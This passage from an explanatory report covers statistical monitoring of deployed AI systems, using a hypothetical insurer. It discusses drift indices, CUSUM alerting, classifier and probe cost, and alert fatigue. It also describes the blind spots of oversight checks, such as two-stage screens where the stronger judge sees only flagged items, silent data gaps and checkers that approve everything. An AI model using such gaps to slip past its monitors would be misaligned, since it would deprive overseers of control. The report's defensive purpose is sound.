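Anthropic used planted cases to compare its automated check with people. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's commands as they worked in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The result doesn't conflict with the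 stress test, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognise than the ambiguous ones used there.

### Shifts in claims and decisions

The insurer can compare today's mix of claims or decisions with a normal period without knowing whether any decision was right. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies it to groups of cooperating language-model agents. The formula adds up one term for each category:

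PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if a category's share hasn't changed and positive if it has risen or fallen.

Suppose the insurer normally approves 80% of claims, and all the extra errors after the update are wrongful denials. Approvals fall to 78% and denials rise from 20% to 22%:

- Approved: (0.78 − 0.80) × ln(0.78 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0005
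- Denied: (0.22 − 0.20) × ln(0.22 ÷ 0.20) = 0.0019
- PSI = 0.0024

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds, with a value below 0.1 meaning no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more meaning a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. The insurer's error rate has doubled, but its index of 0.0024 is far below all of these thresholds. Approvals would have to fall to about 66% before the index reached 0.1.

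The fixed limits are mainly at fault because they ignore the number of claims. With 4,167 claims an hour, a drop of two percentage points is already unlikely to be due to chance after one hour. *A critical review* cites a proposal to replace the limits with statistical tests, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides a standard error for the index, which would make such a test possible.

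A rare category can raise the index above 0.1 by itself. If hail claims rose from 0.5% to 5% of the total after a storm, they would add about 0.104. If a category appeared for the first time, the index would be infinite, so the insurer would have to merge that category with another.

A shift in inputs, like the one the hailstorm caused, doesn't prove that the system has become less accurate. If the system is good at hail claims, its error rate could even fall. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should separate harmful shifts from benign ones instead of reacting to any change.

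Accuracy can also fall when the inputs haven't changed. The nine o'clock update altered the model, but customers kept sending the same kinds of claims. The drop in accuracy may not show in the outputs either. If half of the new errors were wrongful payments, the approval rate would stay at 80% and the PSI would be zero. The correct answers can also change while the claims look the same, for example if a court rules that standard policies cover hire cars after an accident.

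*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that a firm can detect changed inputs without knowing the correct answers, but needs those answers to detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes one way to estimate accuracy without them, but says that such estimates are feasible only with added assumptions about how the data has shifted. The insurer therefore has good reason to have adjusters check a sample when the PSI is high, but can't conclude from a low PSI that the decisions are right.

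### Overrides, complaints and appeals

People can recognise errors that no rule or model was designed to detect. Employees can override the system's decision, by rejecting or changing it, within minutes, weeks before an appeal arrives.

A low override rate is weak evidence that a system is working well. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people's willingness to object depends partly on what they are reviewing. Testers in its study also rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the insurer's adjusters approve almost everything, the decisions may be good or the adjusters may have stopped reading them.

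The reasons people give for objecting can be more useful than the number of objections. After the update, complaints that the insurer ignored a document might rise from 2 a day to 20 while the total number of complaints barely changed. To notice this, the insurer would have to sort complaints by reason on the day they arrived, which a language model could do cheaply.

### What it costs to check every output

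The Anthropic classifiers whose overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% are designed to block help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the first figure from the amount of text that the classifiers would process in 1,000 real exchanges, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the second. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs on the way there:

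| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and the answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

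The probe reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so running it on every exchange takes almost no extra computation. In a month of real traffic, it sent only 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design probably explains only part of the drop, because the earlier system refused just 0.073% of real requests in the paper's comparison.

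Google reported similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the combination may be no more accurate. A simple probe missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those hidden in very long documents. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of the long ones. An insurer with claim files of several hundred pages would need to test its probes on files of that length.

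According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. *Exstill* also notes a drawback of two-stage checks: the stronger classifier examines only what the first, less compute-intensive one flags. If the insurer's first screen passed a wrong denial, the stronger judge would never review it.

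### Before or after the decision takes effect

The insurer can check a decision before or after it takes effect. Checking beforehand delays every decision by the time the check takes to run. Five seconds would hardly matter for a claim that normally takes days, but would make a telephone assistant very awkward to use. Checking afterwards adds no delay for the customer, and the insurer can spend less by checking only a sample of decisions.

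A blocking check prevents harm even before anyone knows about the failure. In the 90-minute incident, a later check that triggered the same alert would have allowed all 125 extra wrong decisions. A blocking check that detected half of them would have stopped about 62.

Blocking checks also hold up correct decisions. If the insurer's check had the same false-positive rate as the quick stage of Claude Code's auto mode, it would stop about 8,300 correct decisions a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 35 adjusters. At the full system's rate of 0.4%, it would stop about 390, which two adjusters could review. The lower rate might come with more missed errors, as it did at Anthropic.

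Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. The insurer could block suspicious payments, which are hard to recover once sent, and review a sample of denials each hour. The hourly review could use a slower judge with access to the whole file. It could also compare many similar claims, which is often the only way to notice a small rise in errors.

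The insurer must also decide what happens if the check crashes. If the system lets everything through, work continues at normal speed but without the protection. If it stops everything, about 4,167 claims pile up each hour. Stopping is the better choice for payments if the bank transfers them only at 6 p.m., since staff may have hours to repair the check before any customer has to wait longer. Letting routine requests for a missing document through would probably do less harm than a backlog.

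When a check keeps blocking an agent, either the agent or the check may be at fault. In either case, Claude Code's auto mode, for example, hands the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

A check can also keep running but stop catching anything. The coffee-ordering agent's gate passed all 220 conversations in one set, which could easily have been mistaken for good news. The insurer could guard against this by regularly testing its check with decisions it should block, and by treating a sudden fall in the number of blocked decisions as a warning sign.

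## Turning a signal into an alert

Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alert reduces false alerts but gives a failure more time to do damage. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with AI models that prove dangerous after release, lists limiting both false alarms and misses among the main difficulties of monitoring. Statisticians have studied the trade-off between false alerts and delay for decades, and their results show roughly how long the insurer should expect to wait for an alert after a failure begins. Suppose first that the insurer learns immediately whether each decision was right.

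### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule raises an alert when a number passes a limit. The insurer's system normally makes about 83 wrong decisions an hour, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about 9. With a limit of 3%, or 125 wrong decisions an hour, the rule would almost never raise an alert by chance, and it would catch the jump to 4% in the first full hour. But a rise from 2% to 2.2% would usually continue for months before one bad hour crossed the limit, with the system making 200 extra wrong decisions a day during that time. If the insurer lowered the limit to 2.2%, about 18% of normal hours would cross it, causing four false alerts a day.

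Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives a similar example from ordinary software. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target for how well a service should work, such as failing on no more than 0.1% of requests over 30 days. A rule that fires whenever the failure rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could send 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its 30-day target.

A common fix is to send an alert only after the rate has stayed above the limit for some time. The insurer's rule waited 20 minutes in the 90-minute incident. Google advises against this for most alerts because the wait is as long for a total failure as for a slight one, and the clock restarts whenever the rate dips below the limit. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and a rule with a ten-minute wait never fires.

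A Shewhart chart is a rule that judges each observation or batch by itself. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain that it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but loses information because it ignores earlier data. Ten slightly bad hours in a row are good evidence of a problem, even if none of them crosses the limit.

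### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. Page introduced it in 1954, and it works in three steps:

1. After each decision, add a score for how strongly the result suggests that the error rate has changed.
2. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. If the sum reaches a set limit, raise an alert.

The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the result after the change, divided by its probability before the change. A wrong decision is twice as likely at an error rate of 4% as at 2%, so it adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02), or 0.693. A correct decision is slightly less likely than before, so it adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98), or −0.0206. One wrong decision therefore outweighs about 33 correct ones. A short run might go like this:

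| Result | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong decision | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 20 correct decisions | −0.412 | 0.281 |
| 1 wrong decision | +0.693 | 0.974 |
| 60 correct decisions | −0.974, then stays at zero | 0 |
| 2 wrong decisions | +1.386 | 1.386 |

At the normal error rate, the sum falls by an average of 0.0063 per decision and keeps returning to zero. After the update, it rises by an average of 0.0079 per decision towards the limit.

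Without the reset, past good performance would hide a new failure. After one normal day, the sum would be about −634. If the error rate then doubled, the sum would take almost 80,000 decisions, or 19 hours, to return to zero.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of limit with a simulated series whose average rises very slightly after observation 500. The rise is invisible on a plot of the raw numbers. With a limit of 2, CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations after it began. A limit of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alert at observation 112.

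### How long detection takes

The average score after the change has a name, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, that the process has changed. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. For the insurer, the calculation is:

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 nats per decision

This is very little, because 96% of decisions are still correct after the update and each correct one is slight evidence that nothing has changed.

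As Xie and colleagues explain, when false alerts are very rare, the average detection delay of CUSUM is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(average number of decisions between false alerts) ÷ information per decision

If the insurer accepts one false alert a month, it accepts one per 3 million decisions. The logarithm of 3 million is 14.9, and dividing it by 0.0079 gives a delay of about 1,900 decisions. At 4,167 decisions an hour, that is 27 minutes, during which the update causes about 38 extra wrong decisions.

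Raising the limit makes false alerts much rarer and adds little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alerts grows exponentially as the limit rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to the limit. The insurer could go from one false alert a month to one a year by waiting less than five minutes longer.

The size of the change matters far more. If the update had raised the error rate to 10%, each decision would carry more than ten times as much information, and the delay would be under three minutes. A rise from 2% to 2.2% would take a day and a half to detect, even with a rule designed for a change of that size.

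The formula is a first-order result, so it is accurate only when false alerts are extremely rare. At one a month, it overestimates the delay. A limit of 14.9 guarantees an average of at least a month between false alerts, but the real average would be more than ten years. The insurer could run the rule on simulated normal days and lower the limit until false alerts came about once a month. A closer approximation puts that limit at about 9.6 and the delay at about 1,100 decisions, or 16 minutes.

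### Checking only a sample

The insurer's adjusters can't check every decision immediately. If they check 1% of decisions, or 1,000 a day, one false alert a month means one per 30,000 checks, and the formula gives a delay of about 1,300 checks. That is fewer than before because fewer checks a month mean fewer chances for a false alert. But 1,300 checks take 31 hours, during which the system makes about 2,600 extra wrong decisions.

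| Average time between false alerts | Delay if adjusters check every decision at once | Delay if they check 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 21 minutes | 21 hours |
| A week | 24 minutes | 27 hours |
| A month | 27 minutes | 31 hours |
| A year | 32 minutes | 39 hours |

A limit tuned by simulation would shorten the 31 hours to about 13. A fixed threshold does much worse with so little data. Adjusters would check about 42 decisions an hour, and on average fewer than two of those would be wrong, even after the update. An alert set at three errors in an hour would give a false alarm more than once a day. An alert set at five would give one about once a month, but it would take an average of 39 hours to catch the update.

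Checking only a sample of decisions also means waiting for the next check. If a firm checks one decision in a hundred and the system fails just after a check, 99 decisions pass before the firm gets any new evidence (Cao, 2026, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*). Cao proves that a rule that chooses when to check based only on its earlier checks can't avoid this wait, which adds to the time needed to gather evidence.

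The insurer makes a hundred decisions in less than a minute and a half. The long delay comes from continuing to sample at 1% after the first signs of trouble. A rule could instead check 1% of decisions normally and all of them once early results looked bad. By Cao's first-order arithmetic, the fastest such rule would need roughly 2,000 decisions, or about half an hour, although Cao leaves open whether any rule can achieve this. Checking every decision would also take about 139 adjusters. Raising the rate to 10% would take 14 adjusters, who could make 1,300 checks in about three hours.

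Unusual inputs can also prompt extra checks. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive checking but can't raise an alert, because some shifts are harmless. Cao's example is a model tested on income data from the American Community Survey. South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California by similar amounts, yet the model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington.

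For the insurer, the method would not have triggered extra checks after the nine o'clock update, because the update left the claims unchanged. To address this, Cao also proposes a hybrid that adds a second trigger based on earlier results. The method can also be costly, because a harmless shift in the claims, such as a run of hail claims that the system handles well, can trigger checks on almost every decision.

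### Where the assumptions fail

These delays depend on four assumptions: the insurer learns the right answer at once, the checks are accurate, errors are independent of each other, and the insurer knows how large the change will be.

The first assumption is the least realistic. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the usual wait for ground truth at days for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. This wait adds directly to the delay, so if the insurer relied on appeals that took three weeks to arrive, even a perfect rule would take three weeks and 27 minutes to raise an alert.

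Indirect signs only partly make up for not having the correct answers. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 payment transactions. Monitoring without the correct answers detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the correct answers.

A second model could judge each decision within seconds, but its mistakes would make each check less informative. Suppose this judge caught 86% of wrong decisions, like the better one in Mohammadi's refund-desk test, and wrongly flagged 3.6% of correct ones. The share of flagged claims would rise only from 5.2% to 6.9% after the update. Each decision would provide about 0.0025 nats of information instead of 0.0079, and the delay would grow from 27 minutes to 86. If the judge couldn't detect the new errors, the delay would have no limit.

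Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how well imperfect signals reveal that a language model has started to make things up while it is still writing. In theory, the signals contained enough information to detect this within about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words), with an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught. Every detector missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and counting the misses raised the average delay to 56–66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the available information.

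Firms can combine a judge's verdicts with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model. The true error rate passed its permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method without the judge's verdicts, which shortened the delay by about an eighth.

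The independence assumption fails when errors arrive in groups. Suppose the system misreads one garage's new invoice and wrongly denies ten of its claims in a row. Those ten errors have one cause, but they add 6.9 to the sum, almost half of the 14.9 limit. Three such batches close together would raise an alert even if the system was working normally on everything else. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives further reasons why interactions with deployed models depend on each other, such as users who adapt to earlier answers and tools that feed results back into the system. Versions of CUSUM for dependent data score each result by how surprising it is given the previous ones, which requires a model of that dependence.

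The insurer also won't know the size of a failure in advance. Its scores are designed to detect a rise to an error rate of 4%, and with these scores the sum grows on average only when the rate exceeds about 2.9%. If the true rate rose to only 2.5%, the sum would tend to fall and might never reach the limit.

One solution is to run several sums at once, designed for rises to 2.2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, and raise an alert when any of them reaches its limit. This is a simple form of what Xie and colleagues call the generalised likelihood ratio method, which finds the size of change that best fits the data. Each extra sum adds some chance of a false alert, so the limits must be slightly higher.

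### When one decision is dangerous

CUSUM works with weak evidence because it combines evidence across thousands of decisions. An alert about a single dangerous decision, such as a large payment to the wrong account, has to be based on that decision alone.

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 100,000 daily decisions, or 0.1%, are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones raises 99 true alerts and 999 false alerts a day. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are true, is 99 ÷ 1,098, or 9%, even though it classifies 99% of dangerous decisions and 99% of harmless ones correctly.

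*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the condition is.

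Axelsson then considered a small computer network with a million log records and at most two break-ins a day, where each break-in affects about ten records. Even a detector that caught every affected record would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, only about 2% of the alarms would be worth acting on.

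The false positive rate therefore matters much more than the catch rate. If the insurer's detector caught all 100 dangerous decisions instead of 99, its precision would still be 9%. Reducing the false positives has a much larger effect:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

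Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, but later evidence supports his argument. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. They consider the base-rate problem a main cause of alert fatigue.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors with the same accuracy erred independently, they would both flag 98 dangerous decisions and only about 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense when a suspicious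 user will leave more evidence, but not when a payment becomes final within seconds.

### Watching many groups at once

The insurer has good reason to monitor groups of customers separately. If it has 40 regions of equal size and the update doubles the error rate in only one, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.05%. Even a rule designed for that small rise would need about 23 days to detect it, according to the delay formula. Xie lists error rates for subgroups among the scores a firm could monitor.

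But every extra detector adds false alerts. If the insurer tracked five measures in each of 40 regions, it would have 200 detectors. If each produced one false alert a month, the insurer would receive 200 a month, or almost seven a day. If the detectors tend to fire together, the total stays the same, but more of the false alerts come in bursts.

The insurer can keep the total at one false alert a month by allowing each detector only one every 200 months. For the error rate in one region with 2,500 decisions a day, the formula then gives a delay of about 2,100 decisions, or 20 hours if the insurer checks every decision. That is much longer than 27 minutes but much shorter than 23 days.

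Repeated checks over time cause the same problem. Itkin notes that a document of about 120 tokens gives a detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of documents, the rate per token has to be about 0.01%.

Very small groups need different treatment. If the insurer receives ten boat claims a day, one wrong decision makes the daily error rate 10%. Google suggests combining small services that are likely to fail together, or adding artificial requests to provide more data. But if the insurer combined boats with cars, the system could get every boat claim wrong without much effect on the combined error rate. Artificial claims cover only some of the ways a system can fail, and if the system handles them correctly, they can hide errors on real claims.

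Google also advises against choosing separate settings for every service, because staff can't maintain them all. The insurer could sort its 200 measures into a few classes by how much harm a failure would cause, and use one set of limits for each class.

### Requiring two time windows

A short time window detects problems quickly but raises many false alerts. If the insurer's rule fired whenever the error rate over five minutes passed 2.8%, it would raise more than 40 false alerts a day. A rolling one-hour window with the same limit would raise one or two a month, and it would catch the nine o'clock update after about 24 minutes. But it would keep the alert active long after a brief problem had ended.

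Google recommends alerting only when the error rate is above the limit over both a long window and a short one. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening. Suppose one garage's invoices cause 60 extra errors at ten o'clock and the problem then stops. The hourly rate would stay above the limit until eleven, but the five-minute rate would return to normal by about five past ten, so the alert would end.

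The usual settings for this method are based on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up the failures its target allows. At a burn rate of 1, a service uses exactly its monthly allowance in a month. Google's suggested rule sends an urgent alert when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. A service at that rate uses 2% of its monthly allowance in an hour. A second rule catches slower problems by sending an alert when the burn rate exceeds 6 over both the past six hours and the past 30 minutes. In both rules, the short window is a twelfth of the long one. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes this method as a feature of its monitoring product.

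The insurer shouldn't copy these numbers. They suit a service that fails on no more than 0.1% of requests. For that service, a burn rate of 14.4 means a failure rate of 1.44%. If the insurer allowed an error rate of 3%, its system would have to get 43% of decisions wrong to reach the same burn rate. The jump to 4% would produce a burn rate of only 1.3. Google warns that for a service with a 90% target, even a total failure could never trigger the one-hour alert. Many AI systems have a normal error rate of several per cent, so their owners need to choose limits based on that rate.

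### When the data stops

All these rules can fail silently if their data stops arriving. Suppose the software that sends checked claims to the detector crashes at 8:50, ten minutes before the update. CUSUM receives no new results, so its sum doesn't change. A chart of recent errors may show zero, which looks like excellent performance.

The insurer therefore needs a separate alert for missing data. If checks arrive at random at an average of 42 an hour, the chance of receiving none in a given 20-minute period is about one in a million, so 20 minutes without a check is a good reason to alert someone. If adjusters do the checks, the alert must account for their working hours, or it will fire every night.

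Partial gaps are harder to notice. A judge might time out on long files, which could also be the ones the system gets wrong most often. If 40% of the results were missing and the software counted each blank as a correct decision, a 4% error rate would look like 2.4%. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 4% would then keep falling back to zero. To prevent this, the detector should leave blanks out of the sum, and a separate rule should compare the number of results received with the number expected.

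Counting results won't reveal a checker that approves everything, so the insurer still has to test it with planted errors. Staff would have to exclude these from the error rate. Otherwise, one planted error an hour among 1,000 ordinary checks a day would more than double the apparent rate and could set off a false alert.

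## What too many alerts do to operators

An operator can handle a limited number of alerts in a shift. When more arrive, some wait for days and others never get read. If the insurer installs the detector with 9% precision, it will get 1,098 alerts a day, 99 of them about dangerous decisions. If an operator needs ten minutes for each alert to read the file and decide what to do, one day's alerts will take 183 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts.

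That might still be worth paying for. The insurer would pay for a little under two hours of work for each dangerous decision found, which is cheap if the decision is a $50,000 payment to the wrong account. But the calculation assumes that the insurer can fill 23 shifts every day, and that reviewers keep reading carefully when they find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven alerts.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

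At ten minutes per alert, one operator position staffed around the clock can handle 144 alerts a day. The table shows what happens to 1,098 alerts a day with different numbers of operators on duty. The waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take longer than others.

| Operators on duty at all times | Most alerts they can handle in a day | What happens |
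|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,008 | The backlog grows by 90 alerts a day |
| 8 | 1,152 | An alert waits 23 minutes on average |
| 9 | 1,296 | An alert waits 4 minutes on average |
| 10 | 1,440 | An alert waits about 1 minute on average |

With seven operators, the backlog keeps growing. After 30 days, 2,700 alerts are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue waits more than two and a half days. If that alert were about the nine o'clock update, the system would make about 5,400 extra wrong decisions before anyone read it. The recorded detection delay would still look fine, because the detector raised the alert on time.

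Eight operators can handle the alerts on an average day, but alerts come in clusters, and a team that is busy 95% of the time has little time to clear a backlog. A ninth operator cuts the average wait from 23 minutes to 4, so the insurer should staff for more than the average load.

### Alerts that nobody investigates

Overloaded operators usually skip some alerts entirely instead of working through the queue in order. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. If the insurer could fill only 15 shifts a day, its operators would handle 720 alerts and leave 378, an uninvestigated rate of 34%. Unless they could tell in advance which alerts mattered, about 34 of the 99 true ones would go uninvestigated, and the insurer would act on only about 65% of dangerous decisions even though the detector caught 99%.

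The survey says alert fatigue sets in when any of three measures exceeds the organisation's own tolerance: the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the share of harmless alerts that staff wrongly class as attacks, or the decline in staff accuracy over a shift. The first measure is misleading by itself, because an operator can bring it down to zero by closing 200 alerts unread in the last half hour of a shift. The insurer could detect this by mixing in old alerts with known answers and comparing operators' accuracy in the first and last hours of their shifts.

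### Evidence from security teams

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications and found that only about 0.01% were linked to real attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. If all nine had done nothing but read alerts for eight hours a day, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one on the quietest days. From 2020 onwards, though, software handled some of the alerts by blocking the internet addresses involved.

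Most of these alerts weren't mistakes by the detector. About 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% were attacks that failed. *99% False Positives*, an interview study of security staff by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most supposed false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate detector would not remove such alerts, because only someone who knows the organisation can explain them. The insurer would have the same problem if a detector correctly reported a jump in denials caused by a batch of duplicate claims.

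Even an operator at the centre who read every alert would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, because network alerts could not have revealed them.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) directly tested whether false alerts make people worse at judging the next one, which the evidence above does not show. Fifty-two volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing programmes, judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. False alarms made up 50% of the total for one group and 86% for the other. The typical participant in both groups escalated about 85% of the real attacks, but the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and a median of only 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the other group.

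Most of the drop from 80% to 33% occurred because the second group saw fewer real attacks, 7 among 50 alarms compared with 25 for the first group. Even with identical judgement, a larger share of its escalations would have been false. With the first group's error rates, the second group's figure would have been about 39%. Both groups classified about three quarters of the alarms correctly, so the experiment is good evidence that false alarms take up time but weak evidence that they impair judgement. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show the effects of months of false alarms. The paper also cites earlier research in which people missed more malicious emails, but only when about 99% of messages were harmless.

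*State of Production Reliability Report* (Srivastava, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 engineers and IT staff, reports that 44% of organisations had an outage in the past year linked to an ignored or suppressed alert. Srivastava's company, NeuBird, sells software for managing incidents. The survey question combined ignored alerts with deliberately suppressed ones, so the 44% could reflect bad filtering as much as fatigue. In the same survey, 78% had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired.

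### Evidence from hospitals and process plants

Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and research in which more than 80% of alarms needed no intervention. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which 70.8% were valid. Both percentages can be true because a valid alarm may need no response, as when a patient's oxygen level drops and then recovers within seconds. A firm that tracks only whether its alerts are correct will therefore underestimate how many waste people's time.

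*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Extra staff would help with overload but do little about desensitisation, which calls for repeating the same alert less often.

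*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* reports nurses' accounts of something like desensitisation. One said she would silence an alarm without checking if it kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because the alarm was off.

The numerical evidence is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The data were self-reported at a single point in time, and busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a before-and-after study in which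 the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, but they still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.

Staff may report little fatigue because they have stopped relying on the alerts, as was the case for one participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* who felt none.

Process plants, such as refineries, go further and set numerical limits. Two widely used guides, the British EEMUA 191 and the American ISA-18.2, treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable during normal operation. At that rate, the insurer's 1,098 alerts would need eight operators on duty at all times. The limit is probably too high for AI monitoring, because a plant alarm should have a known response, such as closing a valve, while the insurer's operator has to investigate before she knows what to do.

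Security work is the closest match to AI monitoring because in both, staff search written records for rare, serious events that an attacker may be trying to hide. O'Brien and colleagues suggest security operations centres as a template for the teams that AI developers would need. Intensive care is less similar, since a nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient. The prompts that interrupt doctors as they prescribe drugs are closer to a blocking check. Evidence from all these settings supports limiting the number of alerts, but none of it gives the insurer a specific limit.

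### Severity levels

The simplest way to protect operators' time is to decide in advance how quickly each kind of alert needs an answer. The insurer might use three levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A suspicious payment that the bank will transfer within two hours, or a jump in the error rate | Phone the operator on duty at any hour |
| Same day | A suspicious denial | Put it in a queue for a decision before the end of the next shift |
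| Review | A small change in the mix of claims | Send no alert and include it in a weekly report |

Each alert level must have its own response, or the levels differ only in name. If the system phones the operator about suspicious denials as well as more serious events, she will soon treat every call as routine.

Severity levels change the order of the work but don't reduce it. If the insurer marked 100 of its 1,098 alerts as urgent, the other 998 would still take 166 hours a day. The insurer would have to move many of them to the weekly report and accept that it would find some failures later.

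Ndichu and colleagues cite several studies critical of ranking security alerts by severity alone, and recommend adding context such as the importance and recent history of the machine involved. For the insurer, the useful context would be the amount of money, how soon it will leave and whether the customer can wait for a correction.

### Grouping alerts and removing rules

One failure can cause hundreds of alerts. If a detector checked claims one at a time, the nine o'clock update could add dozens of alerts an hour, all with the same cause. The insurer could combine alerts that share a software version and a reason for denial, then send the operator one message listing the claims. If a group averaged ten alerts and took 15 minutes to review, the day's review time would fall from 183 hours to about 27.

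Grouping can also help the operator see the cause, because 80 denials that all ignored an attachment are much more informative than one. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which has security analysts label clusters of similar events instead of single events. In its evaluation, this reduced the analysts' workload by about 90%. Roelofs (2024) combined weak alerts to find attacks at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The method found all 592 known attacks with two false positives.

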